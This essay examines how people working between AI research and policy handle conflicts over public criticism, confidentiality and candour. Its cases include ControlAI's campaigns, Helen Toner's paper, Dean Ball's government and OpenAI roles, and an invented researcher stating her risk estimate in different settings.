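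In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter came a week after the warnings from Anthropic's researchers, so it can't be credited entirely to ControlAI's briefings. The bill can be credited more to the briefings, since Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, was already reporting on attempts to ban the technology in both countries on the day that Coxon resigned.

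Even committed supporters may have different goals from the campaigners. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, led ControlAI's effort in Parliament. In an interview for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026), she called superintelligence an existential risk but also complained that Britain was falling behind in AI. For her, success included both recognition of the threat and serious investment in British AI.

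In their assessment, lgonza and their co-author call ControlAI's campaign one of the fastest in recent British politics, at about 94 legislators a year with roughly three staff briefing them. Both disclose that they belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found. Their comparison also mixes different kinds of legislator. Only about 46 of the 125 legislators were MPs, or some 35 a year, whereas the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about twelve months. The People's Pledge had well-connected founders and a popular cause, though, so ControlAI's result is still respectable for a group that started with no contacts in Parliament.

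The backbenchers who signed also do not run the government. The same assessment found that from late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 documented meetings on AI with the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

The campaign's success rate probably overstates how well bluntness works, because a legislator who agrees to meet a group called ControlAI is likely to be curious or worried already. Cold-emailing every legislator reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, since the least interested never reply. Nobody gave similar legislators a softer briefing for comparison, so a pitch about biological weapons might also have won just as many signatures for a different statement.

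Cautious advisers also see a biased sample of the evidence. They hear about the person who lost standing after talking about superintelligence, because that makes a good story, but conversations that went well often have to stay private. Advisers who never raise extinction also never find out how their own contacts would react. ControlAI's briefings at least produced a result that could have embarrassed the group, and the signature rate of one in three was far higher than experts had told it to expect.

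## When does public criticism damage a policy coalition?

People who disagree about how bluntly to talk to lawmakers often want the same laws, so they have to decide whether to criticise each other in public. Public criticism does the most damage just before a decision, when opponents are looking for something to quote and a private message could have fixed the mistake. Public criticism is easier to justify when the people responsible have ignored private warnings, or when others are still relying on the mistake.

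### The same correction in a journal and in a campaign

Suppose a parents' group, a trade union and a group of AI researchers are campaigning together for a bill on accident reporting. The parents' leaflet says that chatbots have given dangerous advice to one child in five. A researcher in the coalition looks up the survey behind that figure and finds that it covered only children who had already complained about a chatbot.

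If the figure had appeared in a journal, she would publish a correction under her own name. The authors might be embarrassed, but later papers would use a better number, and she would get credit for the correction. It wouldn't matter much if this took six months.

But the legislature votes on Thursday. If she posts her correction on Monday, a company's lobbyist can tell every legislator that the bill's own supporters say its figures are wrong. Even if she adds that the bill is still a good idea, the lobbyist will leave that out. The parents, who have kept quiet for months about their doubts over the researchers' talk of extinction, may then see no reason to stay quiet.

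Suppose her post would lower the bill's chance of passing by 5 percentage points. If opponents found the mistake themselves, the chance would fall by 20 points, because the coalition would seem to have hidden it. Silence is then better for the bill only if opponents have less than a 25% chance of finding the mistake, since 25% of 20 is 5. A private message to the parents' group is better than either, provided the group fixes the leaflet in time. The group should also tell legislators who have already read the leaflet about the mistake, whatever the effect on the bill's chances.

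Restraint has benefits beyond the next vote. If a researcher publicises an ally's mistake, the ally may not share the next draft in time for the researcher to catch another. AI companies also don't usually publish the flaws in their own lobbying, so a legislator who hears doubts about only one side may misjudge which has the better case.

One argument for open criticism is that it can reach other people who have seen the mistake. If a parents' group publishes a wrong figure, ten other groups may copy it, and a private message to the parents' group won't reach them. Private criticism also depends on the goodwill of the person who receives it, who may be the critic's employer or donor.

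Silence also makes experts less useful as witnesses. When a senator hears that an expert supports a bill, Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds that the bill is good by:

P(support | good bill) ÷ P(support | bad bill)

If an expert would support 90% of good bills and 30% of bad ones, the expert's support should triple a senator's odds that a bill is good. If loyalty to the coalition makes the expert support 90% of both, the senator learns nothing from that support. Outsiders who notice that a coalition's experts never disagree with it have good reason to stop listening to them, even when the experts are right.

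### Helen Toner's paper

In October 2023 Helen Toner co-wrote *Decoding Intentions* for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. She was also then on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. The paper is about "costly signals", which CSET defines as statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if the sender backs down. One of its three case studies covers how companies release language models.

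That case study compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. In a passage that The Decoder quotes, the paper says this showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

The comparison was relevant to the paper's question and ordinary by research norms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saw it as a director harming her own organisation. According to Futurism, he wrote in an email that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he added.

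Altman was right that a director's criticism carries weight. Directors see confidential information, so readers will assume that the criticism rests on more than the public record. Many people also think that directors can question the chief executive in private and vote to fire him, and in return should resign before criticising the organisation in public.

That bargain suits an ordinary company better than it suited OpenAI, whose board had a duty to a public mission. If every director who thought the company was neglecting the mission resigned, only satisfied directors would be left to supervise it. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, told Axios (2023) that Altman had often cited the board's power to fire him as something that should reassure governments. The board would be less reassuring if its members could only praise the company in public. CSET's readers also couldn't have trusted an analyst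 who was free to praise OpenAI but not to criticize it.

The paper added to a fight that had already begun. Toner said that Altman lied to other directors after the paper came out to try to push her off the board, and that by then they were already talking seriously about firing him (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quotes, thought the paper was a pretext, because removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority on the board.

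The board fired Altman, the chief executive, that November. He was back within days, and Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Because the failed firing preceded Toner's loss of her seat, the paper was at most one cause of it. She also continued to work in policy, and was CSET's interim executive director when 80,000 Hours later interviewed her.

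Toner could have taken the same criticism to the board, but it might not have achieved much. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley, in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, described Altman's resistance to oversight and said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict doesn't show whether McCauley was right. A private complaint also wouldn't have reached CSET's readers, who were policymakers who wanted to know which companies' promises to believe.

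### ControlAI's deepfake campaign

Before its parliamentary briefings on extinction, ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people. It said on its web page that anyone could make one from a single photo or ten seconds of someone's voice, and that people often used them for fraud, harassment and sexual abuse.

In a 2026 comment on Gabe Alfour's post about the "spectre", Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called ControlAI's deepfakes campaign misleading. He said it greatly exaggerated the problem of deepfakes, relied on cherry-picked statistics and created a mood without making arguments. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith and really wanted to slow AI down.

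Alfour replied that the page was part of a public campaign and so wasn't written in "LessWrong English". He translated some of it to show that it did contain arguments, for example that deepfakes make identity theft much easier. He said the full case was in a policy report on the same site.

This is a good defence of the page's style, since a campaign can use short, vivid sentences and still be accurate. It doesn't answer the charge of cherry-picking statistics, because cherry-picking is misleading in any style. But Habryka didn't say which statistics he meant, so readers can't tell whether the charge was fair.

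Habryka thought ControlAI had broken the research norm of informing people instead of manipulating them. Alfour complained that Habryka had made an accusation without ever sending him the argument for it, although they could message each other privately. Alfour asked to see the argument and said it might have been better to have it while the campaign was running.

Private criticism would probably have been better, at least as a first step. During the campaign, it could have led to a correction while people were still reading the page. By 2026 ControlAI had moved on to other work, so the public criticism came too late to fix the page or do the campaign much harm, and mainly damaged goodwill. Alfour accused one critic of failing at basic reading comprehension, and another commenter reminded him that the critics were his allies.

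Still, Alfour could hardly expect all criticism to stay private, because his own post had publicly accused testing groups and think tanks of avoiding the subject of extinction. The public argument may also have helped people deciding whether to fund or join ControlAI, who needed to know how it had campaigned before.

### Jason Green-Lowe and the donors

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws. In 2025 its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote on the EA Forum that its usual donors had declined to keep funding it and that it would have to close unless it found money within 30 days. He argued that people worried about AI should fund more advocacy and less research.

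To support this, he counted the people working on AI governance in the United States, using organisations' websites and LinkedIn. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out CAIP's ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1, so his conclusion doesn't depend on leaving them out.

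Green-Lowe compared researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor is very useful to 1,000 builders, but five surveyors and one carpenter won't build many houses. The comparison fits papers that only help advocates, but it works less well for research that companies or government laboratories can use directly, such as a better way to test models. It also assumes that someone already knows which law would work. If nobody does, more advocates may only get a bad law passed sooner.

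Researchers would see the posts as a normal argument about how to spend money. People who care about message discipline could object that he was criticising allies in front of opponents. He wrote that some organisations focused on catastrophic risk try hard to look like mainstream think tanks, and that politicians who see through this won't trust them. Anyone who believes in David Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" would gladly quote that as support.

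Green-Lowe kept to policy norms in other ways. He said CAIP had persuaded three congressional offices to accept its edits to their bills, but he wouldn't name them because that would be "a serious breach of DC norms". He also left his list of researchers and advocates out of the post, partly because many of these groups value discretion, though he offered to consider sharing it with people who had a good reason to see it. This protected the people involved but kept most readers from checking his count or his best evidence that CAIP was effective.

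Green-Lowe had little to gain from raising the matter privately again. The donors had already turned him down, and a public appeal might reach new ones. He also had an obvious stake in the matter, since his own group, CAIP, needed the money. A donor might agree that the field needed more advocates and still doubt that CAIP was the right group to fund. CAIP worked hard, holding 406 congressional meetings in under two years, but none of the bills it had edited passed. Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress.

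### Jack Clark and David Sacks

*Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) is a speech Clark gave at an AI conference in Berkeley. He described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was "deeply afraid". He compared recent models, which sometimes seem to know that they are AI systems, to a hammer that comes off the production line and says it is a hammer. He wanted the public to make companies like his own share data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving AI systems.

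Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, replied on X the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends rules to its own advantage, here supposedly by frightening lawmakers. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

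By research norms, Clark did something admirable when he stated an uncomfortable belief about his own company's product. Sacks treated the speech as disguised lobbying. People who heard or studied it mostly disagreed with Sacks about the motive. A reporter in the audience wrote in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that the speech felt genuine, and added that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't involve making powerful enemies. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also judged that Clark was sincere. But sincerity doesn't disprove the whole charge, because a company can benefit from a rule its founders honestly believe in.

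Clark's candour didn't satisfy everyone who shared his fears, either. Albergotti quotes Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, who accepted that Anthropic's staff were worried but thought their worry made the company hypocritical for building AI at all.

A week after Sacks's post, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) set out how much the company and the administration agreed on, including a $200 million agreement with the Department of War and Anthropic's praise for the president's AI plan. It answered Sacks directly on start-ups by pointing out that SB 53, the Californian transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. But it did not mention Clark's essay or his fear. Within eight days of Clark asking the public to demand more information about AI, his company was defending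 its loyalty instead.

Clark probably couldn't have avoided this by speaking privately. He was arguing that the discussion had to move beyond conferences and Washington, not correcting anyone's mistake. Sacks also had older complaints about Anthropic, which had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and then supported SB 53. A less vivid essay would have given Sacks less to quote that day, but it wouldn't have removed those disagreements. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026, after leaving office, he was still accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture.

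### The economists who left OpenAI

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he wrote that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which summarises a WIRED report. Four anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings on AI's harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures.

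OpenAI denied the allegation, saying that it had expanded its economic research and still published rigorous work. Particle News reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a memo after Cunningham left that OpenAI should build solutions as well as identify problems. That is a reasonable ambition for a company, but it doesn't explain why the company would need to hold back a finding about a problem.

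If the sources are right, OpenAI broke the research norms of publishing what one finds and not favouring a result. The harm can be large even if every published paper is correct. Suppose a team does one study on each of 20 occupations and finds that AI cut jobs in ten and raised pay in the other ten. If the company publishes all ten studies that found higher pay but only two that found job losses, readers will see job losses in 2 of 12 occupations, about 17%, when the true share is 50%. Once readers suspect this, they will also discount the company's accurate positive findings.

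From OpenAI's perspective, the leak to WIRED broke confidentiality and gave opponents a reason to dismiss all of its economic research as lobbying. But the economists seem to have tried private criticism first. Cunningham gave his warning internally, and the public learned of it only through the leak. A private warning also couldn't help the officials who were using OpenAI's studies to plan for job losses, because they couldn't know what the studies left out. Cunningham now evaluates AI systems at METR, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*.

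## How do people who cross between research and policy manage the conflict?

Most people who cross between research and policy follow one set of norms at a time. They publish freely before and after a government job and hold back during it, or they leave a company so they can publish again. Others try to follow both sets at once by using disclaimers, written guarantees or a technical annex. Terms agreed before starting a job seem to protect people better than disclaimers added later. Under any of these arrangements, a witness must still decide what to say when a senator asks for a number.

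### Dean Ball in the White House

Dean Ball has alternated between writing and government work more visibly than almost anyone in AI policy. He wrote a newsletter on the subject, then spent four months of 2025 in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as the main drafter of President Trump's AI Action Plan. He left in August, went back to writing, and joined OpenAI in July 2026.

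When Ball worked in the White House, he could hardly say anything as himself. He wrote after he left that people who had only exchanged text messages with a junior staffer would tell their friends they had spoken to "The White House". A staffer therefore can't float an idea in public to find out what is wrong with it. In an interview for *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), recorded on his last day, he said that he likes to try on ideas "like hats", and that a staffer who did so would cause incidents and probably lose the job. He thought this was right, because staff represent the president and not themselves.

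He also had to be careful about what he put in writing, because the Freedom of Information Act covered everything he wrote on official devices. His political enemies could request it and publish it out of context. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said that the law has a huge effect on what federal employees say. Researchers who are used to working out their ideas in long messages to colleagues would have to change how they think as well as how they publish.

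Most of the work on the plan went into "clearance", which here means getting other agencies to agree to the text. Ball wrote the first draft in about two weeks, and by late April it was roughly 75% the same as the version published in July. He spent the time in between getting agencies to agree to it. He sent each one only the recommendations that concerned it and the paragraph introducing them, so he was running somewhere between 20 and 40 negotiations at once. Agencies saw the whole plan only at the last minute, which reduced the risk of leaks and kept officials from objecting to parts that didn't concern them.

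Journal reviewers, by contrast, read the whole paper, and their objections to sections outside their own subject are welcome. Ball partly made up for the missing criticism by having AI models role-play the agencies and raise objections before the real officials did.

On his first day he could spend 20 or 30 minutes on a difficult question, but within a month he had only about five. He told Statecraft that ideas had to arrive "fully baked" and that he had done most of the research behind the plan before he joined. That is a good argument for alternating between research and government, because people can criticize an idea publicly while its author is outside government, before it enters a process with no room for public criticism.

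The drawback is that the public hears an incomplete account while the person is in government. Ball has since said that he disagreed with some of what the administration did on science funding and skilled immigration, but these issues weren't part of his job and he didn't think they were worth resigning over. To keep himself honest, he wrote himself a letter before he started, setting out what he believed and what would make him quit. One of his conditions for quitting covered the kind of thing the Pentagon did to Anthropic in 2026, when it declared the company a supply chain risk. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he would have resigned over it if he had still been in the administration.

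A letter like that takes little effort to write and is probably useful, because people are bad at noticing when a job has changed their minds, though only the person who wrote it can enforce it.

Ball still keeps confidences. His essay names none of the colleagues it describes, and he wouldn't tell Statecraft who had given him one especially good piece of advice because he hadn't asked that person's permission. Readers can learn from him how the process works, but they can't check most of his stories with others who were there. Tom Westgarth, who worked on AI in Britain's technology ministry, also waited until he had left to publish his criticisms. In *Accurate Maps, Wrong Country*, he warns that his experience covers only part of the government.

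Speaking afterwards can limit opportunities. Ball has heard a rumour that young people who want a job in the Trump administration can damage their chances by reposting him. But he says he talks to friends in the administration almost daily, so the damage is uneven.

### Miles Brundage leaves OpenAI

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years, finally as its senior adviser on preparing for artificial general intelligence. He resigned in October 2024. He gave several reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* and said he couldn't rank them.

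One was that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important, because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles. He had helped write several versions of the company's rules and still thought some limits were reasonable in industry, but OpenAI's limits had become too much for him. He also lacked time for much of the research he wanted to do, and he had already told OpenAI's executives and board most of what he thought they needed to hear.

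Brundage also left because of bias, both real and perceived. He thought people were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. He wanted policymakers to act faster on AI, and he had noticed that people often dismiss industry warnings as hype. By leaving, he could make the same argument and expect more officials to believe it.

In exchange he gave up inside information. He judged that the public evidence was enough to justify urgency. Relying on that evidence is reasonable for someone urging governments to hurry, but less so for someone who wants to influence how a company uses its unreleased models. Ball moved in the other direction for this reason. He told The Cognitive Revolution that many of the most important decisions would concern models used only inside the companies, and that from outside he couldn't get beyond "abstract intuitions".

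When Brundage left, OpenAI also lost someone who argued for policy research from within. It split up his team, and the economists went to work for the new chief economist. One policy researcher resigned soon afterwards, partly because Brundage and the team were gone. The complaints that OpenAI was holding back unwelcome economic findings came about a year later, and nobody can know whether Brundage would have prevented them by staying.

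Unlike Jacob Coxon, he left on good terms. He recommended OpenAI as a place to work and thanked Sam Altman for comments on his farewell post. The company offered his next project funding and early access to its models, and promised not to review what he published. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because even money without conditions could make him look less independent. He also expected some people to dismiss him for his connections to effective altruism, although he had often criticised the movement. Fortune (2024) compared his resignation to Altman's quarrel with Helen Toner, since both involved someone at OpenAI having trouble over research they wanted to publish. The comparison was partly fair, but it made an amicable departure sound more like a dispute.

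### Speaking in a personal capacity

People who don't want to resign can say that they are speaking only for themselves. Whether their employer allows it depends on the job. In Congress, each office sets its own rules about what staff may post, and neither chamber has a policy for all staff, according to Roll Call's *Influencer or Hill staffer* (2025). Hart, a former legislative director who now makes political videos, advised staffers to tell their office's communications team about their posts and to avoid naming their boss. She chose not to post as a staffer because she was 28, already found it hard to be taken seriously, and feared for her job.

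Her advice protects the member of Congress more than the staffer. A post that doesn't name the boss is less likely to end up in a story about the boss, but anyone can look up where the staffer works.

Ball has more freedom at OpenAI, and his experience shows how little a disclaimer can do. In an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, he said that people in the AI industry had silently come to accept that machines would replace humans as the main force in society, and he urged his audience to reject this. The student newspaper identified him as an OpenAI executive in its headline, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026). OpenAI published the text on its website in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), to which Ball added a note that the views were his and not necessarily those of the company or its other employees.

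The note is accurate, but it appears on a page with OpenAI's name at the top. Readers may reasonably assume that the company liked the essay enough to publish it, which is a weaker form of endorsement. Similarly, Paul Christiano gave a disclaimer, but the headline about his estimate of takeover risk still mentioned his OpenAI board seat.

A disclaimer tells people who has approved a statement, but it can't make them forget that the speaker's job is why they are interested in it. A newspaper that would have ignored the same words from someone without the job title will put the title in the headline. A disclaimer also can't show what the speaker has left out because of the job. Someone who knows that an unreleased model has dangerous abilities has to avoid mentioning them in a "personal" essay about AI risk, and readers won't know that anything is missing.

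Official spokespeople and White House staff can't credibly speak in a personal capacity, because nobody would believe they were off duty. The approach works best for people whose jobs have little to do with the subject, who also have the least need for it.

### Agreeing the terms first

Before he accepted the job at OpenAI, Ball got the company to agree that nobody there would approve or edit his newsletter, his X account or his forthcoming book. In *That Untravell'd World*, he told readers that he couldn't have accepted otherwise. He might still be unable to discuss lawsuits involving OpenAI, future products or other confidential plans. He expected to change his tone to suit the job, as he had in the White House, where he says old Washington hands found him unusually frank, but he said the choice would be his. In *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, his new boss, Jason Kwon,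 told Axios that the two of them wouldn't always agree, "which is a good thing".

Publishing the terms was sensible. If OpenAI started to edit Ball's newsletter, he would have to break a public promise or admit that the arrangement had changed. Readers also know the exceptions, so when he says nothing about a lawsuit, they can take into account that he may not be free to discuss it.

It is too early to say how well the terms work. OpenAI published the Harvard lecture, which criticised an attitude that Ball thinks is common across the industry rather than a decision by OpenAI. A better test will come when he opposes something the company wants. Ball has said he would consider leaving if his team turned out to be "window dressing", or if the company gave in too easily to government pressure. He also thinks that if he ends up disagreeing with all of OpenAI's positions, he isn't doing his job.

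The guarantee doesn't remove suspicion either. The Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*, a profile by a group that tracks moves between government and industry, lists the OpenAI post under "industry affiliation", alongside the think-tank fellowship he has kept. Readers of his next legislative proposal will have to decide how much each job influenced it.

Few people can bargain as Ball did. He had a large readership and a book contract, and OpenAI had approached him. The evaluators who won the right to publish about AI companies had to accept redactions. A new graduate who asks a ministry for editorial independence will probably lose the job offer.

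Fellowship programmes help by setting some of the terms for everyone, including who pays fellows and who supervises them. TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress and committees. It pays the fellows, and congressional rules forbid the host office to contribute, according to TechCongress' *How to host a fellow*. But fellows must follow Congress's ethics rules and the office's own rules, and they report directly to a senior member of the office's staff, according to TechCongress' *the Congressional innovation Fellowship*. The Horizon Institute similarly pays its fellows' salaries, while the host organisation fully supervises and directs their work, as Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) explains.

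This is the programmes' formal answer to the charge that donors control the fellows. It also means that a researcher who joins an office has to adopt its norms on the first day, whatever the programme's position on openness. To prepare new fellows for this, TechCongress taught them in 2026 how to write a congressional memo and plan a hearing, and held sessions on the norms and hierarchies of different offices.

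Fellows can still write and speak publicly. TechCongress asks its senior fellows to write about their experience and give occasional talks on it, according to a notice carried by America's Future (2026). The host's rules still apply, so a fellow with unfinished papers should ask before accepting who has to see a draft and how long those reviewers can take to reply.

Others do research inside government, where they can also advise on policy. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for UK AISI and became its chief scientist. When he was deciding whether to join, he asked what he would work on if others were already covering evaluations. Someone answered "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with topics. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving says he then spent most of his time on research into safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and also advised on evaluations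 and diplomacy.

In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave in 2026, Irving recalls that about 80% of his technical advising was at first on his own specialism, but after two years about 80% was spread across most of the institute's research teams. He had thought joining the institute meant giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He now calls that "a bad take", because he found far more scope for independent research than he had expected when he worked at an AI company. He also thinks the institute's results earned it more freedom from normal government procedure.

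Irving is recruiting for the institute in the same post, so he has a reason to be positive. Some of his evidence is public, such as the institute's results on Anthropic's Mythos. The rest is his assurance that a lot happens behind the scenes, which readers can't check.

Researchers who join government may still be excluded from classified discussions. A UK AISI official told GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that slow and restrictive security vetting can keep experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. Ball says officials in Washington sometimes classify a discussion to limit who can attend. A researcher who plans to influence policy from inside government should therefore ask about vetting as well as publication.

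### A short memo and a long annex

An official can put the numbers in an annex so that a busy minister doesn't have to read them all. The figures and doubts missing from the invented memo on activity logs would fit in a half-page annex, with a link to the study.

The IPCC manages a similar conflict on a large scale in its climate reports. Under its guidance, authors should give a "traceable account" of each important judgement in the body of the report, describing the evidence and how far experts agree. A minister can read just the summary, while a sceptical adviser can check the basis for a word like "likely".

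People tend not to read annexes, so a doubt that would change the decision has to go in the memo. Officials may also hesitate to write down numbers that could be released under a freedom-of-information request, even though agencies can withhold some internal advice. Ball kept some of his more speculative work private. He says he wrote plans for a range of AI scenarios while in government and left them out of the Action Plan. Officials could still use the plans, but outsiders couldn't tell him which ones were wrong.

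### One credence in four settings

Suppose a researcher called Nadia thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years. She and all the figures below are invented.

If someone asks Nadia for her number, she can give the same one everywhere or openly decline to answer. She changes only whether she brings it up herself, depending on the setting.

**In a seminar**, she should bring it up:

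> I think there is about a 15% chance that AI causes more than a billion deaths or a permanent loss of human control by the end of 2036. Ten of those percentage points come from loss of control and five from misuse. This is a judgement, and a good argument could move me to 5% or 30%.

She doesn't have to recite every reason for her estimate. But if she got the 15% mainly by averaging her friends' estimates and lets the audience believe she worked it out independently, she is deceiving them, because they will count the same opinions twice.

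**In an official's briefing**, Nadia is on a year's loan to a federal department and writes for its secretary:

> We recommend funding a unit to plan for AI emergencies, at $100 million a year for ten years. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade run from below 1% to above 10%, and the unit is worth its cost if the chance is above about 0.5%. The annex gives the calculation, the estimates and our own views.

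The annex assumes that a catastrophe would cost the country $20 trillion and that the unit would cut the chance of one by a hundredth of whatever it is now. The unit therefore breaks even at a chance of:

$1 billion ÷ (0.01 × $20,000 billion) = 0.005, or 0.5%

If the secretary asks what she thinks, Nadia can say, "I'd say about 15%. That's my own view, and the department doesn't have one. My co-author would say 2%, but we both recommend the unit." If a reporter asks, she refers them to the press office, so she tells them nothing but doesn't mislead them.

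She could leave her 15% out of the memo because the recommendation doesn't depend on it. But a $25 billion programme that would cut the risk by another hundredth would break even at 12.5%, so it would be justified on her estimate but not on her colleague's. If she recommends it and writes only that "experts consider the risk serious", she is deceiving the secretary, who can't see that the decision depends on one official's guess.

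**In sworn testimony**, she is back at her university, and a Senate committee has asked her about a bill on accident reporting. Her opening statement can leave out the figure as long as it gives a fair idea of her view:

> I think AI could cause a catastrophe within ten years, and that this is likely enough for the government to plan for it. Many qualified people think I'm wrong. I would support this bill even if the risk were far smaller, because companies should have to report serious accidents.

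If a senator asks how likely the outcome is, she says, "About 15% by the end of 2036, Senator. I can't show you data that proves it, and some experts would say less than 1%." She can add what she thinks follows from that estimate, as Ball did when he said that even a 10% or 20% credence in a sudden leap in AI's ability to improve itself was high enough to start planning. If the senator asks about something she learned in confidence at the department, she can say that she can't discuss it in public. The committee then knows that something is missing and can ask for a closed session.

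Perjury law is a poor guide to honesty here. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered truthfully that his company had once had one, but didn't mention his own. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't perjury, because the lawyer should have asked again. Nadia would likewise deceive the committee without committing perjury if a senator asked about the next ten years and she replied that today's systems can't cause a catastrophe.

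**In a coalition letter**, she signs alongside a parents' group and a trade union:

> We disagree about how dangerous AI will become. Some of us worry most about children, some about safety at work, and some about losing control of future systems. We all support section 4, which would make companies report serious accidents within 72 hours.

Suppose a researcher wants to sign a joint letter that gives no number because the signatories don't share one. If a reporter asks for hers, she says, "About 15%, speaking for myself. The letter doesn't take a position on that, and some of the people who signed it think I'm wrong." She should tell her allies before she signs that she will answer this way. They may decide they don't want her signature, but she has to accept that risk to stay honest and keep their trust.

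Nadia can't sign a draft saying that no signatory expects a disaster if readers will take that to mean that none of them thinks one is reasonably likely. A sentence such as "the risks of AI are manageable with sensible rules" is harder to judge. She may believe it about the accidents the bill covers, but readers will take it as her opinion of AI as a whole, so signing it would deceive them. She could ask the coalition to change "the risks of AI" to "the risks this bill covers".
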